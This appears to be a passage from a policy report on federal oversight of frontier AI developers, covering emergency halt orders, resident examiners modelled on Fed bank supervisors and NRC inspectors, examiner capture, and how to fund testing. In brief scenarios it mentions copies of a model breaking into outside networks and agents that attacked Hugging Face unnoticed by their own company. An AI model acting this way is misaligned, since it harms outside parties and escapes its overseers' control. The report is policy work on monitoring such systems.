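Suppose the standing team discovers at noon on 1 March that copies of Heron inside Calder are breaking into outside networks. A senior official could order Calder to stop using the model immediately. The order would lapse at noon on 4 March unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a time limit that ARI does not specify. The government would have to show substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

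ARI's order lasts three days, compared with 45 under the FRONTIER Act. That leaves little time to prepare a case about an unfamiliar system, but a standing team would already know Heron and where to find its logs.

For dangers not immediate enough to justify an emergency order, ARI would require each framework to state when the developer must stop developing or using a model. It also suggests a halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. An examiner could then block a release just by disagreeing with the developer, so Congress would need to add a deadline and a right of appeal.

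ARI presents these rules as a replacement for ad hoc intervention. Besides the June directive against Anthropic's models, it cites a request that month for OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. The request gives some support to ARI's claim that the administration regularly prevents releases, but a request is weaker than an order, and two cases are not many.

### The Federal Reserve's standing teams

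ARI models the standing team on the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, which also supervises banks. The Fed's regional branches assign a dedicated team to each large banking group, generally one with at least $100 billion in assets. According to the Fed's review of a 2023 bank failure, examiners meet managers regularly, read internal risk reports and examine particular subjects in detail. They also examine several banks on the same subject at once to compare them.

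Each year the Fed rates these groups on their capital, their liquidity (whether they can pay out money when customers want it), and their governance and controls. It uses four grades, from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2". Examiners record each fault as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". After a deficient rating, the Fed normally seeks a memorandum of understanding, which is an informal agreement to fix the faults. It can also take formal enforcement action against unsafe practices. The ratings and findings are confidential.

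The banks pay for this supervision through a levy. For 2024, the Federal Reserve charged 51 companies a total of $721 million, the average of its estimated costs over three years, according to its *Supervisory Assessment Fees*. Each company paid $50,000 plus a percentage of its assets. The rate was about 0.003 per cent for companies in the top categories, so a $1 trillion bank in those categories would have owed about $30 million.

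The Fed does not work out the cost of supervising each bank, so a troubled bank pays no more than a sound one of the same size and category. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds a surcharge for banks that need more supervision (OCC, 2025). The surcharge makes troubled banks cover more of the cost they cause, but it gives them another reason to dispute their examiners' findings.

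### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served mostly technology and life-science companies. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, so it would lose heavily if many customers withdrew their money and it had to sell those bonds.

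The group moved into the Fed's programme for large banks in February 2021, after its assets passed $100 billion. The Fed had raised the threshold from $50 billion in 2018, which delayed closer supervision by at least three years. The Fed began assembling a dedicated team only after the group had moved, partly because senior officials did not want supervisors to apply the stricter rules early. The team was not due to take over until July. In December 2022 it had 15 of its planned 20 people, which was still more than half the number that CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation could pay for.

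In November 2021 examiners reported six faults in how the bank managed its liquidity. They considered rating its governance deficient, but the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and officials decided they needed more evidence. The lower rating came in August 2022, and the Fed then started drafting a memorandum of understanding. On 1 December the team warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest weakness in a recession and that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. The Fed was still working on the memorandum when the bank failed, seven months after the downgrade.

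When it failed, the bank had 31 open findings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). The oldest dated from June 2019. In its review, the Fed put the bank's managers first among the causes, but also blamed less assertive supervision after 2018. Supervisory staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

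Written testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead compares the Fed's supervision to management consulting and argues that examiners needed to focus on core financial risks more than they needed to be tougher. The list of findings partly supports this, since only seven of the 31 were about liquidity or interest rates and many of the others concerned computer systems. But examiners had identified the liquidity problem 16 months before the bank failed. Better priorities might have made them act sooner, but the bank also needed a firm deadline for fixing the problem and a penalty for missing it.

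The Fed has since moved towards the view in the testimony. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told staff to focus on material financial risks and to describe each fault specifically enough that a bank knows what to fix. They also told examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that faults have been fixed, unless the Fed has rated those auditors unsatisfactory. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners did not report the general weakness of internal audit until May 2022, so under this rule they might have accepted the auditors' assurances for years.

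The Fed also planned to cut its supervision staff by roughly 30 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025). The Fed now intends to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026). That could again leave a fast-growing bank under lighter supervision for longer.

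### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) initially licenses a nuclear plant for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time. During the licence period, inspectors check that the operator is running the plant safely. The government began stationing some inspectors at plants in a 1974 trial. It expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

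Each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. In the morning, according to an NRC booklet, operators brief them in the control room and they attend the plant's planning meeting. They may then watch a repair or a safety equipment test, read the operators' logs, or check that the plant has fixed faults it recorded earlier. The inspectors sometimes work at night or at weekends, and workers can bring them safety concerns. Specialists from regional offices carry out other inspections. The resident inspectors' findings appear in public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's customers could not see the Fed's findings.

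A resident inspector may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC also discourages residents from socialising with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with those employees.

### What the plants pay

By law, the NRC must recover about 100 per cent of its budget, excluding certain exempt activities, from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2026 this came to $818.8 million of a $971.5 million budget, or 84 per cent, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Taxpayers cover most of the rest, including some work on new types of reactor and fee exemptions for universities.

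The NRC charges $337 an hour for licensing reviews, inspections and other services to a particular company. For certain work, applicants for advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, which excludes most overheads.

These hourly charges are user fees, and they bring in $188.2 million. The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees, which work like a levy. Each operating reactor pays $5.554 million a year, plus $325,000 towards overseeing spent fuel and closed reactors. The NRC sets the main fee by dividing the cost it must recover among 95 reactors, so when one closes, the others pay more.

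The new fee rule also caps what the NRC can charge for some reviews. President Trump ordered fee caps in May 2025 to enforce deadlines for the agency's decisions. The NRC will set those deadlines in a later rule. Like the FDA's targets, the caps give the NRC a financial reason to finish reviews quickly.

### Fewer inspection hours

In March 2026 the NRC voted to cut back its routine inspections. With related changes, this would reduce inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC also reports that in April it approved plans that roughly halve the resources for security inspections. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, who will take on some of the visiting teams' work. They will also help with engineering inspections and provide extra capacity when needed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing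 Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

The NRC defends the cuts by arguing that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections rarely find anything. But a plant may be careful partly because it expects an inspection, so few findings do not prove that the inspection is useless. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, an NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

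Critics in the same article worry more about the agency's independence. Trump's orders let the White House budget office review and approve reactor safety rules. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, recalled that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese regulators had effectively let the plant's owner police itself.

### What an examiner could see inside an AI company

The government learns from a release test what Heron could do on the days it was tested. An examiner based at Calder could see, months earlier, which of the company's systems the unfiltered version could reach and whether anyone responded to security alerts. The examiner could also find out whether managers had dropped a planned test or overruled a worried employee. All of this would be possible even if Calder didn't intend to release the model. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies would have the same advantage,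 but ARI's examiners would always include public officials, even if private firms later took over part of the work.

Before the July test, a resident examiner at OpenAI could have asked how the company had isolated its agents from one another and from the internet. Nuclear inspectors similarly check safety equipment before an emergency. The examiner would have been less likely to notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because OpenAI's own staff did not notice it. The agents also wrote far more than one person could read, so an examiner would need direct access to the logs, rather than just the company's summaries, and software to search them.

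Capability evaluations would still be necessary with permanent examiners. An examiner watching Calder's engineers could not tell whether Heron was able to help design a virus, because finding out takes specialists and a proper test. A release also gives officials an obvious moment to decide, whereas under continuous supervision they can always wait for the next examination, as the Fed did with Silicon Valley Bank. Congress could prevent such delays by requiring a repair date for every serious finding. If Calder missed the date for securing the unfiltered version of Heron, its engineers would have to stop using that version until it was secured.

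### Capture and leaks

An examiner who spends years at one company relies on its staff for explanations and may come to see problems as they do. The company may also be the examiner's best-paying future employer. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict moves between the government and the developers. Seven years at one company seems too long in a field changing as fast as AI, but an examiner who left after a few months would barely have learned how the company worked. Replacing one member of a team at a time would bring in fresh judgement while keeping most of the team's knowledge of the company.

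Rotating examiners does not protect them from pressure from above. According to the Federal Reserve, its staff told Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 to expect a memorandum of understanding on its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Examiners at an AI company could be just as reluctant to report problems if the White House wanted the company's next model released quickly. Written findings would at least record what examiners had told their superiors, especially if the regulator had to publish any left unresolved after a set time.

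Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since an examiner might see training methods, unreleased products or even a model's weights. Most of the work would not require a copy of the weights, and examiners could read the most sensitive documents on the company's own computers. A team that examined several developers could compare their safeguards, but might also carry one company's secrets to another. ARI's blueprint would keep the quarterly reports confidential, apart from summaries on safety and oversight, and would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests.

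The Fed published more than two dozen confidential documents about Silicon Valley Bank, but only after the bank failed. Secrecy is easier to justify for banks than for AI developers, because a bad rating could make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure that examiners were trying to prevent. An AI developer does not face that danger. Publishing a flaw in Heron's filter could help attackers, but Calder could repair the filter first, and the regulator could then publish the finding without the details an attacker would need.

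## What a federal programme would cost and who could pay

A federal programme that tested 25 frontier models a year might cost between $55 million and $130 million, with staff as the largest expense. The biggest developers earn more than that in a day, so the industry could easily afford it. Deciding how to collect the money is harder, because whoever controls it gains some influence over the examiners.

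### Staff

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency asks for $16.05 million on top of CAISI's base of $11 million. It plans to spend the increase like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million |
| Contracts and other outside services | $5.7 million |
| Equipment, communications, maintenance and supplies | $4.4 million |
| Grants, travel and other costs | $0.9 million |

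The request would add 34 posts, including AI evaluators, data scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. Because posts take time to fill, NIST budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time people in the first year. Most of the specialists would earn either $143,913 or $169,279. With benefits, a post filled for the whole year would cost about $200,000 on average.

Other estimates are higher. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works out what bills would cost, put the cost of a NIST employee at $270,000 a year for one small AI bill (CBO 2024) and used $250,000 for another. IFP's figure of $350,000 includes overheads, which may explain some of the difference.

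None of these figures shows how much it would cost to hire someone away from a frontier developer. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI special authority to hire technical experts, according to ArentFox Schiff. OpenAI's blueprint suggests copying the hiring rules of the federal semiconductor programme, but Khan points out that those rules speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap with industry.

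With the extra money, NIST expects to publish eight rapid evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four. The target rises to 12 a year from 2029. CAISI also does assessments that it does not publish, so it can test more models than it reports on. But Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, so the published reports would probably cover only a minority of them.

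### Computing, model use and contractors

Khan expects that on $100 million a year, CAISI would be constrained mainly by access to expert staff and classified computing, rather than ordinary computing. A classified system needs secure premises, staff with security clearances and an approved way to bring in a developer's model. Other agencies would also need channels for sharing secret information about weapons and cyberattacks with CAISI, and Khan notes that no usable ones exist yet.

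METR's investigation of OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access, which gives a rough idea of the cost of running models. If 25 tests a year each used that much, the bill would be $10 million. Congress could require developers to give government testers the free access that OpenAI gave METR voluntarily, so that a developer could not withdraw it.

Outside contractors could supply biologists, build practice networks, or attempt the same tasks as a model so that the results can be compared. NIST has requested slightly more for contracts and outside services than for its own new staff.

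The estimate below assumes a staff of 150. AISI tested just over 30 models in its first two and a half years and had more than 100 technical staff by the end of that period, so 150 people would not be excessive for testing 25 models a year. The amounts for computing and contractors are guesses, as is the higher figure for pay.

| Part of the programme | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
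| 150 staff, at $270,000 or $500,000 each | $40.5 million | $75 million |
| Model use in 25 tests, free or at $400,000 each | $0 | $10 million |
| Secure and classified computing | $5 million | $20 million |
| Contractors | $10 million | $25 million |
| Total | $55.5 million | $130 million |

Staff would cost more than computing even if the computing figures doubled. IFP's estimate of $84 million for CAISI's existing tasks and AISI's spending of roughly $80 million a year both fall within this range. The president's request of $27 million would cover about half of the lower estimate.

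Placing a permanent team of 20 examiners at each of five developers would add 100 people and $35 million a year to the programme, at IFP's rate. Developers would also have to pay their own staff to answer questions, prepare documents and give examiners access.

### The $100 million in the June draft

The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Obernolte, the draft's lead sponsor, thinks CAISI probably needs close to that amount. The money would have paid for more than testing, since, as Bullock explains, the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of the rules for developers and the licensing of IVOs.

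An authorising law sets up a programme and often states how much Congress may spend on it, but the agency can spend the money only after Congress appropriates it, usually for one year at a time. If the June draft had become law, CAISI would not have received any of the $300 million until Congress appropriated it. CBO's estimates for the two small AI bills include the same condition.

Congress can also fund an office that it has never authorised. It has appropriated money for CAISI, which FedScoop notes lacks a formal authorisation. An authorisation would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre and would give its supporters a funding figure to cite, but they would still have to persuade Congress to appropriate the money every year.

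In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved another Obernolte bill, which would authorise a much smaller sum of $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure. The $20 million would double CAISI's current budget but cover only about a third of the lower estimate above.

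Any increase also has to compete with NIST's other work for funding. The president's request would cut the agency's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million while increasing CAISI's budget (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). Quantum research alone would lose $29.5 million. The House's version would give the laboratories slightly less than the president requested.

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a lot of work for the Under Secretary's office but does not authorise the $100 million or any other sum. The office would write rules, license IVOs and receive a summary from each large developer, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of models. Congress could appropriate money for this work without an authorisation, but the bill contains no figure to start from.

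The bill's only fee covers the cost of registering large developers. To register, a company gives its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. If this work took two full-time officials at CBO's higher rate of $270,000 each, five developers would each pay $108,000. The fee could not be spent on testing a model, licensing an IVO or preparing an emergency order. A developer that failed to register or pay on time would owe a penalty of $10,000 a day.

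The office might not be able to spend the registration fees. Agencies generally have to hand the money they collect to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it, and the bill does not explicitly authorise the Under Secretary to keep the fees.

### Five ways to pay

The table rates each source of money. "Speed" covers how soon the money would arrive and whether it would keep up with a growing number of models.

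| Source | Stability | Independence | Speed | Burden on new entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Low, because Congress decides every year | High from developers, low from politicians | Quick to start, slow to grow | None |
| User fee per model | Low, because the number of models varies | Moderate, if the result does not affect the fee | Grows with the workload | High without waivers |
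| Industry levy | High | Moderate, because so few companies would pay | Slow to start, then steady | Low if tied to revenue |
| Direct payment by the developer | Moderate, because clients can leave | Low | Very quick | High |
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | High once it is running | High if developers do not control it | Slow to start | Low if contributions depend on size |

An appropriation keeps developers' money away from the people who judge their models. But a White House that disliked CAISI's findings could ask Congress to cut CAISI's budget, and specialists may not want to leave secure jobs for an office whose funding could shrink the next year. Bullock argues that the government cannot build this expertise in days or months once a crisis has begun, so an unstable budget could do lasting harm. Congress could reduce the problem by appropriating money that CAISI can spend over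 several years.

A user fee would give the testing office more money in a busy year, although the office would still need time to find and train more testers. The fee would also give developers a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one. It would leave the office short of money for work that no developer requests, such as studying Chinese open-weight models or designing next year's tests. Drug companies received review deadlines in return for their fees, and AI developers would probably want deadlines too.

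A levy can pay for work that no developer requests, and a developer cannot avoid it by submitting fewer models. Its main weakness is that few AI companies would share the bill. The NRC can divide its annual costs among 95 reactors. If five AI developers paid equal shares and one dropped out, the other four would each owe a quarter more. A company that supplied nearly half the budget would also have considerable influence when Congress reviewed the programme. Congress could limit that influence by setting the levy formula in law instead of having the agency negotiate it with developers every few years.

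New York has already chosen a levy, which makes large developers pay the state's direct and indirect costs of administering its AI law, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The levy covers far more than the FRONTIER Act's registration fee. Smaller newcomers pay nothing, because a developer counts as large only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

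Each large developer in New York will owe a "pro rata" share, but the law does not specify whether shares are equal or depend on revenue. The state's AI office could settle this in its rules. The law does not require the office to test models, so the office should cost much less than a federal testing programme. If the FRONTIER Act displaced the state's rules for developers, the office would have little to administer or charge for.

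If developers paid auditors directly, the audits would need no public budget, and an auditor could start as soon as a developer signed a contract. But auditors would have a reason to please the companies that hire them, as auditors in Gujarat did. Khan compares the cost of audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer.

A pooled fund would separate payment from the choice of evaluator. Anthropic's June framework mentions both a common industry fund and random assignment, and the government could combine the two. It would set a price high enough for a proper assessment and collect the money from developers. It would then exclude evaluators with ties to the company under review and choose among the rest by lottery. The fund would pay the evaluator regardless of its findings. Two assessments a year for each of five developers, at $2.5 million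 per assessment, would cost $25 million a year.

A lottery needs several qualified evaluators without ties to the developer, so the fund could also help new organisations enter the field. Anthropic wants governments to support such new entrants. Khan warns that whoever gives out these grants influences which methods and assessors grow, and might quietly favour those that suit the industry. Developers should therefore not have a majority on the fund's board.

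The government's own testers would probably be best funded by an appropriation for the first few years, then by a levy. The office would need to hire people and build secure computing before it could collect much from developers. For private evaluators, a pooled fund seems better than direct payment, though it would take longer to set up.

### Splitting $100 million among five developers

The table shows three ways to divide the cost of a $100 million programme among five hypothetical companies. Company A earns $68 billion a year, four times the $17 billion that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. The programme tests 25 models a year, so the fee per model is $4 million.

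| Company | Annual revenue | Models tested | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Fee per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $68 billion | 8 | $20 million | $45.3 million | $32 million |
| B | $50 billion | 7 | $20 million | $33.3 million | $28 million |
| C | $20 billion | 5 | $20 million | $13.3 million | $20 million |
| D | $10 billion | 3 | $20 million | $6.7 million | $12 million |
| E | $2 billion | 2 | $20 million | $1.3 million | $8 million |

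A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue takes in about $185 million a day. At that rate, it would take in the $4 million fee for one model in about half an hour, a $20 million equal share of the programme's cost in less than three hours, and the cost of the whole programme in 13 hours. Revenue is not profit, but charges this small would hardly affect such a company's plans. A delay could cost it much more than the test, so it might be willing to pay a higher fee for a faster result.

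How the cost is divided matters more to company E. It would pay 1 per cent of its revenue under equal shares, 0.4 per cent under the fee per model and less than 0.1 per cent under a levy based on revenue.

The choice of method would matter even more to a sixth company with $600 million in revenue and one model to test. If the companies split the cost equally, it would pay $16.7 million, or 2.8 per cent of its revenue. If the office charged per model and lowered the fee to keep its income at $100 million, it would pay about $3.8 million. If the cost were divided by revenue, it would pay about $400,000.

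Revenue is also an imperfect basis. A company that sells phones or advertising as well as AI could dispute for years how much of its income comes from AI. A company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers might earn almost nothing from it, and so would pay little even if the model needed close supervision. Congress could base each share on revenue or AI spending, whichever gives the larger amount. The FRONTIER Act already uses both measures to sort developers into tiers.

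With a fee per model, the office's income would depend on how many models developers submitted. If they submitted 15 instead of 25, the office would collect $60 million but would still have to pay the same staff. It would then have a financial reason to treat minor updates as new models. Small updates should cost less to test than new models, so a fair schedule would need several rates and a rule for choosing among them.

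### What the Supreme Court allows

A federal agency has limited power to charge companies, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. A general 1952 law lets agencies charge for services. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a yearly fee of 30 cents per subscriber that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed on cable television companies to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court held that the law allowed a fee for the value a company received, but not for the cost of protecting the public. A broader reading of the law would have raised the question of whether Congress had given the FCC the power to tax.

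CAISI therefore could not use the 1952 law to charge developers for the whole programme, because tests for biological weapons risks mainly protect other people. It might be able to charge for something a developer requested and could use, such as a certificate. But while testing is voluntary, a developer could avoid that charge by not requesting a test.

Congress can authorise a broader charge if it does so clearly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), a pipeline company argued that the fees funding the Transportation Department's pipeline safety programme were really a tax, and that Congress had given the department too much freedom to set them. The Court unanimously upheld the fees, holding that Congress had given the department enough guidance whether or not they were a tax. Congress had specified which companies had to pay and what the money was for. It had also required the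 department to base the fees on the length of a company's pipelines, the amount it moved through them, its revenue or some combination of these, and had capped the total at 105 per cent of the programme's appropriation.

The pipeline law is a good model for an AI levy. Developers rather than taxpayers would pay for the testing office, and Congress would still decide each year how much it could spend. The office's funding would be less stable than if it could spend the levy automatically, but Congress would keep more control over the office.

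In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a levy on telecommunications companies that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, using estimates from a private company that runs the fund. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a maximum rate or amount, but the Court disagreed, 6–3. The law required the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount for purposes that Congress had described, and the majority found that this limited the FCC enough. The FCC could also use the company's help because the FCC made the final decisions.

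The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would probably survive a similar challenge, since the bill requires the Under Secretary to collect enough to cover a specific task. The fee applies only to registration, so a levy for testing would need its own clear provision. Congress would have to specify which developers pay, how to calculate their shares and what the money is for. It would not have to set a maximum, but doing so would be an easy precaution because three justices dissented in 2025. A private body could also run a pooled fund for evaluators if a government agency approved the contributions and kept final authority over how the fund worked.
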